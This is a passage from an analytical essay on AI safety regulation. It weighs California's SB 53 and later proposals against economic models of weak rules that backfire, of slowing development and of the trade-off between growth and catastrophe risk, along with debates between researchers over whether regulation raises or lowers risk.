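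California is considering tougher rules. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to recommend them, and in November the officials proposed minimum state standards, compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. These are still only recommendations. They support the idea that incidents lead to harsher proposals, but the incidents happened while SB 53 was in force, so having a mild law did not prevent the harsher proposals.

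Suppose a harsh law would cost $6 billion a year and lower the chance of catastrophe to 0.02 percent. Compared with that baseline, the milder invented law allows $1 billion more expected damage a year but costs $4 billion less, a net gain of $3 billion. The gain is real only if the milder law keeps the harsher one from passing.

### Models of rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak regulation can be worse than none when it covers only the businesses that adapt AI models for particular uses. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported the result more broadly, without that condition, in *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026).

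In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general model and invests in its safety, then a specialist firm adapts the model and can make it safer still. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product:

developer's profit = *δ* × *r* × final safety − *c*₀ × (developer's safety investment)²

specialist's profit = (1 − *δ*) × *r* × final safety − *c*₁ × (safety added by specialist)²

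Here *δ* is the developer's share of revenue, *r* is revenue per unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety for each firm. Suppose *r* is 4, both cost factors are 1, and the firms split revenue evenly. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit of safety. The product's safety level is 2, and each firm earns 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. The developer can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 alone, because the specialist can't sell the product otherwise. The developer's profit rises to 3.2, the specialist's falls to 0.64, and safety falls to 1.6.

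A rule that covers both firms can do the opposite. If the developer must provide a safety level of at least 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4, safety rises to that required level and each firm earns 3.36. Without the rule, both invest too little because each gets only half the revenue its own effort brings in.

In the full model, the firms negotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists alone still backfire in a wide range of cases, provided the developer would have invested something in safety voluntarily. The 1.6 requirement would look like an improvement against a baseline of no safeguards. This result doesn't count against SB 53, which regulates developers. The result is more relevant to rules that cover only businesses using AI, for example to screen job applicants.

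Weak rules do not backfire in every model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents. Minimum safety levels raised investment whether they applied to the developer or to its customers, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model partly to that model's simpler cost assumptions and lack of competition between customers. Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so it provides little evidence about the disasters that SB 53 targets.

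### Models of slowing down

A stricter kind of rule would limit how fast AI improves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

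The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1 percent without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If they used all of the computing power, each halving would take about three months, or roughly 17 months in total. The whole period can last at most 30 months, so the plan is possible only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17 ÷ 30), and nobody has measured its productivity.

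Gan's proposed policy starts with a period of only safety research and then repeats the original path of development. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In the most cautious version, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

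Gan calculates the 8 percent figure for the least productive safety research with which the policy still works, and the 75 percent figure for more productive research. Full speed would be even more dangerous with the less productive research, so the comparison understates the policy's benefit in that case. But Gan also assumes in the baseline that no developer would slow down voluntarily, despite citing an argument for doing so from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

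Delay alone doesn't help in this model. Some of the danger comes from each step to a more capable AI system, and some from every month that a dangerous system is in use. Slowing down without doing more safety research leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second.

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much danger faster growth could justify. In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should stop using it when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones starts with a ratio of about 6. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the ratio takes 40 years to reach 10. People would by then be 55 times richer, but they would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. Under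 another standard assumption, in which each doubling adds less than the last, society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer, even when everyone agrees on the growth rate and the danger. Jones's baseline is a society that can stop developing AI, so his model doesn't show what one state can achieve while developers elsewhere continue. In a 2025 paper he calculated that spending at least 1 percent of national income on reducing AI risk would be justified in most of his scenarios. That figure is for total spending, and only the part that companies wouldn't have spent anyway is a cost of regulation.

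### The argument that regulation raises the risk

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (1a3orn, 2023) tells four short stories, meant as illustrations rather than predictions, about how strict rules could go wrong. In the first, a manager orders a safety researcher to stop investigating a model's possibly dangerous capabilities and work only on meeting outdated requirements. In the second, a regulator approves computing power for military contractors but refuses it to a small group doing harmless safety experiments. In the third, a frightened United States bans most AI research, which moves to countries that care less about safety. In the fourth, licensing eliminates freely available models and gives a few companies enormous power.

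All four claims describe what happens with the law in place, so even if they are right, the law could still be better than the baseline. They also fit SB 53 poorly, because it lets companies choose their own safety methods, doesn't ration computing power, and exempts small developers from its main duties. They fit California's November proposals better, since standards set by the state can become outdated and limits on research can push that research elsewhere.

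*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will pass off new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid certification, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. This warning already applies to SB 53, but companies have less to gain from doing so because the law requires a report rather than certification for a new model.

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) argues more generally that governments have little reason to care about long-term or global dangers and tend to favor small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. One reader replied that companies care mainly about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their assets for. For example, a farmer who is about to retire won't ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This is a good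 argument about damage to the owner's own property, but an AI company's share price doesn't reflect harm to others that the company will never have to pay for.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that supporters know regulation often misfires but think having none would be worse. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that people who expect disaster should be especially careful not to make things worse, since their best hope is that they are mistaken. Ngo also feared that governments might handle the technical problem worse than companies, or use AI to establish totalitarian control. They disagree largely about the baseline, since someone who puts the risk of disaster without regulation at 80 percent can accept a clumsy rule that someone who puts it at 10 percent should reject.

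In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett suggested a test for a one-year pause. About 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived, a pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to save lives among people alive today. Kokotajlo accepted the figure and guessed that a well-timed pause would lower the risk by more than 10 points. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10 percent, so a reduction that large would have to remove nearly all of it. The 0.7 percent figure is close to the largest share of people who could die because of a one-year delay, since even very good AI would take time to prevent most deaths.

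Kokotajlo proposed that, at a minimum, companies report what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for thinking them safe. SB 53 later required something similar but weaker. Some people who usually distrust regulation now support mandatory disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

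Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the claim that safety rules would give China the lead. The paper notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a lead gained by abandoning safety rules would not last. It adds that clear rules can encourage investment. But the small gap also weakens the case for regulating in only one country. If foreign developers are only months behind, a law that slows American ones will prevent less harm worldwide.

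### Two versions of the nuclear analogy

Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, rejects the comparison that supporters of regulation often make between AI and nuclear weapons, which governments have partly contained through inspections. Inspectors can find uranium plants, but a data center training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Countries also lose much more by forgoing AI, which can help discover medicines, than by forgoing nuclear weapons.

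Koonin is right about copying, but his example of a hidden training run is a fairly small model trained on rented computers. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide, at least until the falling costs that Sytsma describes allow smaller groups to train similar models.

Opponents of AI regulation compare AI with nuclear power, where they blame regulation for stopping a useful technology. The comparison holds up well in one respect, the risk that rules will change partway through a project. American reactor builders suffered most when requirements changed during construction, and California proposed much stricter AI rules only 14 months after passing SB 53. A developer planning a model today can't be sure which rules will apply when it is finished.

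Much of the rest of the comparison with nuclear power doesn't apply to AI. Nuclear power declined partly because electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose, while demand for AI is growing quickly. SB 53 doesn't require a license, so finished models don't have to wait for one. The large death tolls attributed to missing reactors depend on coal plants having replaced them. When a rule delays a new AI model, most users keep using an older one, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the deaths this causes.

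American nuclear utilities also set up their own inspection body, in 1979, but this is weak evidence that AI developers would regulate themselves. The utilities acted only after the Three Mile Island accident, and under a federal regulator that could shut their plants. Most of them also had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and they have had no accident as damaging to the whole industry as Three Mile Island was.
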